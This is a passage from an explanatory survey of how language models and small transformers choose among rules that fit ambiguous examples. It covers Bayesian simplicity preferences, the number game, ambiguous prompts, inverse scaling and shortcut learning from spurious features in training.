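In their first task, Deora and colleagues used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a fixed number of preceding symbols, called the chain's order. An order-3 chain can reproduce any order-1 chain if its probabilities depend only on the last symbol, so a sequence from an order-1 chain is compatible with both orders. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on an equal mix of order-1 and order-3 sequences. They then compared the transformers' predictions on new sequences with counts of what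 had followed the last symbol earlier in the sequence and counts of what had followed the last three. The predictions matched the one-symbol counts on order-1 sequences and the three-symbol counts on order-3 sequences.

The second task was linear regression, where each output is a weighted sum of the input numbers. In the simple version, the second half of the input numbers had no effect on the output. With 20 input numbers and 15 examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, but only one gives zero weight to the last ten numbers. When the examples came from the simple version, the transformer's predictions were closest to the predictions of that solution.

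Deora and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule. For a sequence *X* of *T* symbols, drawn from an alphabet of *V* symbols, the probability of the sequence under chains of order *s* is approximately:

log *p(X | s)* ≈ Σₜ log *p̂*(*xₜ* | previous *s* symbols) − ½ *Vˢ*(*V* − 1) log *T*

The first term measures fit by adding up how well a chain of order *s* predicts each symbol when its probabilities *p̂* are the frequencies in the sequence. The second term is a complexity penalty, in which *Vˢ*(*V* − 1) is the number of probabilities that define such a chain.

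With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 of these probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalties are about 17 and 154. If the sequence came from an order-1 chain, both orders fit about equally well, so the simpler one scores better by about 137 on a logarithmic scale, an enormous margin. If it came from an order-3 chain, the extra memory improves the fit by a roughly constant amount per symbol, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length. An improvement of 0.5 per symbol would put order 3 ahead after about 270 symbols.

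This penalty arises automatically because *p(X | s)* averages over all chains of order *s*, and most of the many order-3 chains predict any given sequence badly. The size principle penalises broad concepts in much the same way.

The explanation assumes that a well-trained transformer predicts as an ideal Bayesian learner would, given the mix of tasks in its training. The preference should therefore depend on that mix, and it does. Transformers that Deora and colleagues trained only on order-3 sequences did not switch to one-symbol counts when the sequence came from an order-1 chain. Making 10% of the training sequences order-1 was enough to produce the switch. When order-1 sequences dominated, the order-3 rule was harder to learn and the transformers tended to use one-symbol counts instead. So these transformers favoured the simpler of the kinds of rule in their training, and had no built-in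 preference for simplicity itself.

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, whose training they did not control. Each prompt contained strings of five to seven bits with one-bit labels. In the ambiguous prompts, both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits" fit every example. On a final string where the two rules gave different labels, GPT-4 mostly followed the first-bit rule. The test covered only one pair of rules, with 50 prompts per condition, and the first bit's position may explain the result as well as the rule's simplicity.

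In a second kind of prompt, the examples fit the majority rule but not the first-bit rule, and GPT-4's answers agreed more with the majority rule. Deora and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can learn the complex rule when the simple one doesn't fit. But every label in these prompts, as well as the expected final answer, was the opposite of the first bit. "Reverse the first bit" therefore fits just as well as the majority rule and is simpler, so the experiment can't show which of the two GPT-4 used.

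### Valid explanations with unnecessary parts

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked models to write down their hypotheses instead of only predicting the next output. The problems in their test set, INABHYD, describe made-up categories and require the model to explain some observations. In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, every sorple is a dropant, every dropant is a gomper, and Angela is a gomper. All three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy. One model gave this explanation and added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows from it.

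Sun and Saparov call an answer weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it exactly matches the simplest explanation. They also compute a quality score:

quality = (average number of uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average number of uses per hypothesis in the simplest explanation)

A use is a step in which a hypothesis helps to derive an observation. An answer that doesn't explain everything scores 0. In the example, the simplest explanation has one hypothesis with three uses. The model's answer has two hypotheses with three uses in total. That averages 1.5 uses per hypothesis, half the simplest explanation's three, so its quality is 0.5. On 100 questions, the score matched the majority choice of three human raters 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a score based on length.

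Models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy on the easiest problems, which had one missing hypothesis and a single level of categories. When problems had several missing hypotheses, adding a second level of categories lowered most models' scores from above 80% to below 50%. The revised version of the paper also tests two stronger reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and o3. In shallow hierarchies, their weak accuracy was often close to perfect, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower. Strong accuracy also fell faster as the hierarchies got deeper.

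These results count against a reliable preference for simple explanations, but they include several kinds of failure. The extra hypothesis about dropants is redundant but changes no prediction. Some models made a more harmful error, also common, by repeating an observation, such as "Shirley is a borpin", as its own explanation, which fits the data but gives no prediction about anyone else. Some answers reversed a relation, turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats", which has little to do with simplicity. A model might also favour simple explanations but fail to find the simplest one in a large hierarchy. Sun and Saparov's eight worked examples in the prompt helped in deep hierarchies when the examples came from equally deep ones, which suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the simplest explanation.

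### When the wrong answers follow a rule

Contradictory training data offer another test. A model that sees each problem with both a right and a wrong answer has to divide its probability between them. If the model generally prefers short descriptions, it should give a wrong rule less probability the longer the rule takes to state.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with worked solutions. In the main datasets, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the share of probability that went to the correct solution:

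share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σᵢ *P*(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that only copies the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. If errors can take ten forms, this model gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 5%, so comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would misleadingly suggest that the model prefers correct solutions.

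In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solutions scored 59.0% when the errors were random. When the errors all followed one false rule, the correct solutions scored 48.8%, falling just below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The model therefore gave the correct rule no advantage over this false one.

Krestnikov then varied the length of the false rule, which added to a product an offset taken from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively, so a longer false rule did not lose more probability. Krestnikov therefore withdraws the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the preference grows with description length. The correct share rises from 55.6% to 71.8% if the correct solution is compared only with the wrong one in the data, but this is because models that hadn't learned the table spread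 their probability over its entries.

What did matter was whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. In a further experiment, the possible wrong answers stayed the same for scoring, and Krestnikov changed how the training data picked one of them. These are the results for a model with 474 million parameters:

| How the data picked the wrong answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
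| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers in the problem (the model never learned this) | 54.8% |
| From three digits | 48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |

The contrast between random errors and the one-digit rule held up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer given by the one-digit rule, with 65.1% of their combined probability. The lower share may also reflect less confidence in the correct answer generally, which the saved data can't separate from a shift towards the false rule.

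The experiments leave room for a preference for simplicity, since a one-digit rule is easier to predict and also takes less space to store. But they are evidence against the idea that a model gives the rule with the shorter description more probability in proportion to how much shorter it is. A rule's length can't matter much unless the model can learn the rule. The results also suggest that consistent labelling mistakes in training data may be harder for a model to disregard than scattered ones.

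### People and models on the number game

The number game, in which players see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them, allows a direct comparison between people and models. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They asked the model ten times whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged, and compared its answers with published data from people.

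After a single example, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a mathematical property with it, such as other multiples of 5. The model accepted little beyond the example. With more examples, it found mathematical rules. With four, its answers matched the Bayesian model of the game about as closely as people's did.

Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of that Bayesian model to see which version best matched each set of answers. The table gives the average divergence, where 0 means identical distributions of answers.

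| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prior weight for rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Prior weight fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the size of concepts | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores priors and uses only the concept with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The prior fitted to people put 90% of its weight on mathematical rules, and the prior fitted to o1-mini put all of its weight there. People and o1-mini differ more in the last two rows. Using a single concept matched people much worse than averaging over many, while the last version, which ignores priors, matched o1-mini best. Such a learner chooses the smallest concept that fits, which isn't always the simplest to describe. After one example, that concept is the example alone, so the last version also accounts for the model's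 caution.

More recent models generalise further from the examples, sometimes too far. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 published psychology experiments into a common format and ran them on 50 language models. In one trial of the number game, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and the question was whether the same program was likely to produce 41. Only two of 11 people said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd.

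Wu and colleagues conclude that the models commit to the first compact rule that fits, while people hedge between "odd numbers" and a similarity-based idea such as numbers in the teens and thirties. They chose this trial because the disagreement was unusually large, and they call it illustrative, not representative. With 11 people, the true rate of acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Hedging between "odd" and ordinary intervals doesn't explain the low observed rate, because 900 of the 930 unbroken intervals between 1 and 100 that contain all three examples also contain 41. The people who said no probably had something narrower in mind, but the trial has no correct answer that could show they were right.

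Both comparisons also set a group of people against repeated runs of one model, and running a model ten times is closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten people. If two out of 11 people say yes, each of the 11 may have committed to a single rule, with the hedging appearing only in the group's average.

Even so, a model's answers vary much less than a group of people's. Across the CogGym experiments, repeated runs of GPT-5.2 had 72% as much variability as people's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 10%. Asking a model to forecast how a group of people would answer matched people's answers better than running it repeatedly. For Gemini on text experiments, the median divergence from people's answers was 0.11 with a forecast and 0.29 with repeated runs. So a model may represent several readings of a question even when its own answers always follow the same one.

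### What committing to one rule costs

Committing to a single rule is often unavoidable. A spreadsheet cell, for example, has to contain something. Doing so does no harm on inputs where all the plausible rules agree, but where they disagree, the most probable rule can give an answer that is probably wrong.

Suppose the office has given its learner only two examples: forward an urgent invoice from an outside sender, and don't forward a non-urgent internal message that isn't an invoice. The learner gives the rule "invoice" a probability of 40%, and 20% each to "outside sender", "urgent" and "invoice from outside". Then a non-urgent internal message about an invoice arrives. The learner will forward it if it commits to "invoice", the most probable rule, but if it adds up the probabilities, it will find a 60% chance that the office doesn't want the message forwarded, because the message doesn't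 fit any of the other three rules.

A learner that has discarded all but one rule also can't weigh how harmful each mistake would be, which can change the best action. Suppose the "invoice" rule has a probability of 60%, so forwarding the message is more likely to be right. Suppose also that wrongly forwarding it, perhaps because it is confidential, does three times as much harm as wrongly holding it back. If wrongly holding it back counts as 1 unit of harm, forwarding has an expected harm of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for holding it back, so holding it back is better.

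The model also can't identify this message as a disambiguating case, so nothing prompts it to ask the user about it, whereas some synthesisers do ask about such cases. Running the model again doesn't help the user either, because if it follows the same rule every time, ten identical answers provide no more evidence of what the office wants than one.

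## Which feature a language model follows when a prompt is ambiguous

When the examples in a prompt fit two rules, a model's answers on cases where the rules give different labels show which one it follows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this test. In one of its prompts, every text labelled 1 is a positive film review and every text labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The model then labels texts for which sentiment and topic imply different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

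Let *h₁* and *h₂* be the rules that label a text by each feature. Every example in the prompt has a label *y* = *h₁(x)* = *h₂(x)*, and every test text has *h₁(x)* ≠ *h₂(x)*. If the model's answer to a text *x* is *f(x)* and *D* is the set of test texts, then for either rule *h*:

*h*-accuracy = (1/|*D*|) × Σ 1[*f(x)* = *h(x)*]

The term in square brackets is 1 when the model's answer matches the rule and 0 otherwise. Each answer matches exactly one of the two rules, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. High accuracy under either rule doesn't mean the model is right, because the examples don't determine which feature was intended.

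The test set is balanced, so a score of 50% can mean that the model has no preference or that it gives every text the same label. A high score doesn't measure the model's confidence, because Si and colleagues record only the more probable label. A model that gives sentiment a probability of 60% on every text scores 100%, the same as a model that is certain.

### What two versions of GPT-3 preferred

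Si and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in January 2023. One, davinci, was trained only to predict text. The other, text-davinci-002, was also trained to follow people's requests (instruction tuning). Each prompt contained 16 examples in random order, eight for each label. The researchers corrected for any general bias towards one label and averaged the results over three sets of examples, with 1,200 test texts.

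They used four kinds of task and took each dataset's own label as the default feature. The table shows how often the models followed the default feature, averaged over the alternative features.

| Default feature | Some of the alternative features | Plain model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | Film or restaurant, length, final punctuation, words in capitals | 89% | 97% |
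| Whether a comment is toxic | Gender, religion or race mentioned, length, words in capitals | 46% | 46% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre, length, negation, shared words | 32% | 66% |
| Whether the answer to a question is yes | Question word, shared words, length of the passage | 38% | 73% |

Both models strongly favoured sentiment. On the sentence pairs and the questions, the plain model leaned towards the alternatives and the tuned model towards the default. When genre competed with the logical relation between two sentences, for example, the plain model followed genre 88% of the time and the tuned model 34%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks, though the two models' pretraining data also differed. The average for toxicity was nearly even, but the plain model still had some preferences, following capital letters 68% of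 the time and length 63%.

These biases help a user who happens to want the feature the model favours. Sixteen ambiguous reviews are enough to get a sentiment classifier. But if a user had given the tuned model the same 16 examples to have it sort reviews by their final punctuation mark, it would have been wrong on 99% of the reviews where sentiment and punctuation imply different labels.

### Steering the model towards another feature

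Si and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt, one at a time. They replaced 1 and 0 with meaningful labels, such as "positive" and "negative". They added an instruction that named the intended feature. They followed each example with a stock explanation, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." Finally, they replaced half the examples with disambiguating ones, labelled by the intended feature.

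This table shows the average accuracy on the intended feature. The columns for default features leave out sentiment, which the models already followed.

| Change to the prompt | Plain model, default intended | Tuned model, default intended | Plain model, alternative intended | Tuned model, alternative intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
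| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Disambiguating examples | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Instructions barely improved the plain model's accuracy but helped the tuned model. Most of the other changes raised accuracy by 7 to 34 points, but the final scores were modest. When the default feature was the intended one, the best change raised the plain model's accuracy to only about 54%, so it removed the model's preference for the alternatives but created little preference for the default.

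Si and colleagues conclude that these changes work best when the model has a weak bias or already favours the intended feature. The results for reviews suggest that the kind of feature matters too. The next table shows how often the tuned model followed the intended feature when it was something other than sentiment.

| Intended feature | No change | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
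|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 8% | 100% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 13% | 38% | 44% | 44% |
| Length | 1% | 72% | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | 3% | about 15% | 50% | 2% |

The model began with a strong bias towards sentiment in every row, but after eight disambiguating examples it sorted almost perfectly by film or restaurant. The same number of examples had hardly any effect for punctuation. The model still followed sentiment 98% of the time, even though sentiment predicted only eight of the 16 labels in that prompt and punctuation predicted all of them.

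Bayes' rule gives an idea of how odd this is. Suppose a learner assumes that each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each example that fits punctuation but not sentiment then multiplies the odds in favour of punctuation by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and eight of them multiply the odds by about 43 million. A learner that started out favouring sentiment by a million to one would end up favouring punctuation by about 43 to 1. It seems more likely that the model barely treated punctuation as a candidate. Si and colleagues similarly suspect that models have trouble recognising some features, such as whether two sentences share their words, and they found it generally hard to steer models towards features unrelated to meaning.

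Label words sometimes affected which feature the model followed far more than disambiguating examples did. In the question task, the tuned model followed the question word ("is" or "was" against "do", "does" or "did") 20% of the time. Disambiguating examples raised this to 31%, while using "be" and "do" as labels raised it to 99.9%.

### People and models on AmbiBench

Unlike Si and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues tested people. They used AmbiBench, the set of short sentences labelled X or Y. Its six features form three pairs: human subject and indoor location; religious leader and pronoun gender; and proper noun and negation. The sentences vary in both features of a pair, but only one feature decides the label.

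In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences, one of each class, and then labelled a third. The instruction either named the deciding feature or replaced its name with "category withheld". Each version had 720 prompts. When the feature wasn't named, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, except that people scored 100% on negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people, a bias that would help only when negation is the intended feature.

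When the prompt named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including models of about the same size without instruction tuning and smaller models with the same kind of tuning, so neither size nor tuning was enough by itself.

The second experiment gave no instruction and up to 20 examples, again with 720 prompts. The person or model saw the right label after each answer, before the next sentence. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the feature and then makes no mistakes. If the two features vary independently and each value is equally common, every example after the first has a 50% chance of showing which one determines the label. The chance that *n* examples identify the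 feature is then 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, or 94% for five.

The best model, text-davinci-002, clearly beat the human participants, who did about as well as two of the plain models. All of them fell well short of the oracle. Comparing people with the oracle is a little unfair, because the oracle is restricted to two possible features, whereas a person might also consider word order or sentence length. Tamkin and colleagues warn that 20 sentences in a row may have tired the participants.

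People may not check a rule against every example either, and apparently often stop at one that is good enough. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) fits small programs to people's wrong answers on puzzles with worked examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to take the least common object, but the most common wrong answer matched the rule "take the rightmost object", which fits the first two examples but not the third.

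Tamkin and colleagues also tried to teach a plain model, davinci, to handle ambiguity by fine-tuning it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks. On the other two tasks, it caught up with text-davinci-002 and did better over the first eight examples. A control version, fine-tuned on the same kinds of sentences but with only one feature varying in each prompt, didn't improve. The model therefore needed practice with prompts where two features competed, not just with the format. However, the held-out tasks used similar sentence templates, so it's unclear how far the skill carries over to other material.

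### When larger models followed an accidental pattern

In these experiments, the researchers made the examples ambiguous on purpose, but correct examples can also mislead by accident. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, "hindsight neglect", the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins money and every bad bet loses it, so "was the bet worth taking?" and "did the person win?" have the same answer.

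In the final question, the expected value and the outcome lead to different answers. In one case, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he wins. The expected value is −0.94 × 50 + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70, so the right answer is no, but a model that follows the outcome outputs yes.

The smallest models answered about half of these questions correctly, as if by guessing. In most model families, accuracy fell below chance as the models grew. McKenzie and colleagues explain that the small models could neither judge the bets nor pick up the accidental pattern, while larger ones picked up the pattern and so were consistently wrong.

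Accuracy often recovered in even larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the accuracy of Google's PaLM model was 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes a reversal of the downward trend. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before they answer. Most scores were close to perfect, and the amount of reasoning made little difference.

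Newer models have therefore mostly stopped following the outcome on this task, but that doesn't prove they calculate expected values. The rule "say yes if winning is more likely than losing" also fits every label in the examples that McKenzie and colleagues print, and it gives the right answer to the final question about David. The question is also worded as whether the person made the right decision, which is a hint that Si and colleagues' labels of 1 and 0 don't provide. The contest questions have also been public for years, so later models may have seen them in training.

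### Tests on more recent models

The GPT-3 models in the studies by Si and Tamkin are several generations old, and their particular preferences may not carry over to current models. More recent tests of related questions cover mostly small open models and reasoning models from 2025.

Gema and colleagues asked reasoning models to predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from habits such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. In the real data, study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without examples, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 rely less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. With 16 example students in the prompt, it kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned.

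Gema and colleagues then built a dataset in which the examples could mislead. Students who studied more had higher grades overall (a correlation of 0.63) but lower grades within each subgroup (about −0.96). The models' typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 points when the examples and the test student came from the same subgroup, and 1.2 to 1.5 points when they came from different subgroups. Increasing the reasoning from about 100 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) didn't reduce the error. This is unsurprising because a model can't infer the level of grades in one subgroup from examples of another.

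Reasoning models can also settle on an accidental pattern in unfamiliar puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes one case in which o3 said the rule for a coloured grid was to delete the most frequent colour. The rule actually depended on a template shape, which happened to be grey, the most frequent colour, in every example.

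### Recognising a task or copying a pattern

One account of in-context learning is that the model chooses among tasks it learned during pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text. Xie and colleagues described this in 2021 as implicit Bayesian inference, according to *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). The prediction for a new input would average over all the possible tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the examples, as in the Bayesian model of the number game.

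When two tasks fit the examples equally well, their odds remain what they were before the prompt. Si and colleagues' ambiguous prompts would then directly show which task had the higher initial probability in the model. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, under this kind of model, added context reduces ambiguity about the task on average. Because this result is an average, some additions may not help, such as the extra ambiguous pairs that Tong and colleagues gave their larger model.

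This account fits much of what Si and colleagues found. Sentiment is a familiar task, unlike sorting by final punctuation. Label words such as "be" and "do" can name a task outright, which would explain why they sometimes worked better than eight disambiguating examples. Instruction tuning could raise the prior probability of standard tasks, such as answering the question. The account also fits the small transformers that follow an in-context Occam's razor, since their preferences depended on the mix of tasks they were trained on.

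The other account is that the model copies surface patterns from the prompt. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier stretch of text like the current one and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This would make a model sensitive to details unrelated to the task. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists several known biases of this kind, including ones towards the most frequent label, the most recent label and words copied from the examples.

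Another task in McKenzie and colleagues' contest shows how the latest example can influence a model's answer. The prompt contains several algebra problems whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a final problem for the model to solve, whose answer is again 39. In some model families, the larger models were more likely to answer 35, though GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. The examples were pairs of whole numbers, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line they fell on. When the two labels strictly alternated, the model ignored the numbers and gave every new pair the next label in the alternation, even if the same pair had appeared in the prompt with the other label.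 Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Reasoning models also copy from examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes cases where a worked example shares wording with the new question and the model reuses the example's steps, and sometimes its conclusion.

Copying alone can't explain the preference for sentiment. Si and colleagues used new texts, shuffled the examples and gave each label equally often, so the model couldn't identify positive reviews from the most frequent label or the order of the labels. It had to recognise sentiment across different wordings. In AmbiBench, the letters X and Y change meaning from prompt to prompt, which also rules out simple copying.

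The Bayesian account doesn't easily explain how models weigh evidence. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four small Qwen and Llama models examples of a rule, such as a hidden arithmetic operation, and changed one example to follow a different rule. This lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. Given those eight examples, a Bayesian learner that allows for 10% of labels being wrong would favour the majority rule by at least 9⁶ to 1, or about 530,000 to 1. In the arithmetic task, when the changed example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the minority rule 81% of the time.

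Jiao and colleagues also found that both rules were detectable in the models' middle layers, but a clear prediction formed only in the late ones. In one test, the final probability of the correct rule was 53% with clean examples. With one example changed, it fell to 39%, and the minority rule had a probability of 22%. Disabling a few attention heads that were sensitive to the changed example improved performance by more than 10%, so these heads cause part of the decline.

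Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found something similar for misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or wrongly labelled examples. They trained two small models to ignore suggested answers. The training removed much of the suggestions' effect, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Most of the errors that cues still caused passed through a few attention heads that had existed since pretraining. Resetting those heads corrected 60% to 91% of these errors.

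The two accounts overlap. Alternating sequences are common in ordinary text, so a Bayesian learner could treat "continue the alternation" as another known task with a high prior probability. But if any prior can be assigned after the fact, the Bayesian account can fit any result. It most clearly predicts that evidence against a task should quickly make the model drop it, and both the punctuation prompts and the experiment by Jiao and colleagues contradict this. Models seem to recognise familiar tasks, but they don't weigh the examples as Bayes' rule requires, and a salient pattern or a single odd example can outweigh the rest.

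### The same examples in a prompt and in fine-tuning

Confavreux and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, using the same pairs of numbers in the same order. For each number of examples, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama3-8B and also gave the original model the examples in a prompt. The two methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs at similar speed, but generalised differently as the number of examples grew.

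With few examples in the prompt, the model tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with an example. It also favoured a boundary at 45 degrees, which separates pairs by which of the two numbers is larger. The model's boundary was too steep when the true boundary was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true boundary was at 60 degrees. Traces of these tendencies remained after 200 examples per label. Fine-tuned models also did best when the boundary was horizontal, vertical or at 45 degrees, but their bias towards 45 degrees was weaker. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning relies more on tendencies from pretraining than fine-tuning does.

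Fine-tuning also made the model's middle layers represent inputs with the same label almost identically and lose much of the other information about them. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the model kept the inputs distinct in all its layers. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on a few examples sometimes generalises less well than prompting with them, although earlier comparisons had mixed results, and which method does better seems to depend on the task.

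Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters showed the same habits, most clearly with few examples, but the task is artificial and the models are small by current standards. Still, a developer who tries out examples in a prompt and then fine-tunes on them shouldn't assume that the model will follow the same rule. Accuracy on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal a difference, so the developer would have to retest any inputs that distinguish between the possible rules after fine-tuning.

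## Spurious features learned in training

When a developer trains a network on examples that fit several rules, the training process determines which one the network learns. Suppose nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and nearly all the camels stand on sand. Both the animal and the background then predict the label. If the developer wants to classify animals, the background is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the right answer in the examples but that the intended rule doesn't depend on. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature.

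### Why the easiest feature comes first

Most networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the usual loss for two-way classification, each example pulls on the weights with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The strength is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. When two features both predict the label, whichever raises *p* first therefore removes most of the pull that would have made the network learn the other.

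*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified version of the cow and camel problem. One number represents the animal and always agrees with the label. Another represents the background, is five times as large, and agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. In a linear model that starts from zero, the background's contribution to the output at first grows 5 × 5 × 0.8 = 20 times as fast as the animal's. The 5 appears twice because the size of the number affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight changes the output. The 0.8 is the 90% of examples in which the background agrees with the label minus the 10% in which it doesn't.

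The result then depends on how the model fits those 10%, the cows on sand and camels on grass. In one version of the problem, the input contained only the animal and the background, so the model could reduce the loss on these exceptions only by using the animal. It eventually did, and it classified new exceptions correctly too. In the other version, each input also had random details, like the exact pixels of a photograph, and the model used them to memorise the exceptions. Its training loss fell to zero while it still relied on the background, so it got new exceptions wrong.

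Real images show the same pattern. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training. On new photographs, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group, meaning the one with the highest error. Larger networks fit every training photograph and did better on average, but their error on the worst group rose above 60%. In a synthetic version, larger models no longer did worse when half the examples were exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons.

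### A proof for a small network

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that training can favour a shortcut in a nonlinear network even without memorisation. Each input is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match (exclusive or, XOR). The third entry equals the label in all but a small share λ of inputs, so it predicts the label by itself, which neither of the first two entries does. The remaining entries are random.

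The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron adds up the entries with its own weights, outputs zero if the sum is negative, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight. Every training step uses fresh examples, so the network has nothing to memorise. The proof then goes as follows:

1. At the start all weights are tiny and every example pulls about equally hard. Training quickly gives each neuron's weight on the third entry the same sign as its outgoing weight, so that the neuron pushes the output towards the third entry.
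2. The weight on the third entry now grows in proportion to its own size, which means exponentially. The weights that detect XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is about √*d* times smaller. Soon the network's answer matches the third entry on almost every input.
3. The typical examples now have a low loss, so their pull shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. This also removes most of the pull towards XOR. The weight on the third entry keeps growing slowly, because the exceptions are too rare to push it back.
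4. After roughly as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if the third entry were random, its accuracy is close to 100% on typical inputs and close to 0% on the exceptions.

The proof assumes long inputs, very small initial weights, a small learning rate and batches much larger than *d*. It also assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so exceptions become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer. The third step needs this last assumption, but the first two don't.

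If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the outcome can change. With 10% exceptions, the weight on the third entry stops growing once the network gives a probability of 90% to the label that this entry indicates. At that point, each typical example pulls with a strength of 0.1, and each exception pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9. Typical examples are nine times as common, so each group's total pull is 0.09 and the two cancel. XOR gives the right answer for both groups, so their pulls towards it add up to 0.18. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove for an idealised single neuron that XOR then overtakes the third entry. In their simulations, this also happened in whole networks when exceptions were common enough, although some neurons continued to respond to the third entry. With 1% exceptions, the combined pull towards XOR is only about 0.02, so learning it takes much longer.

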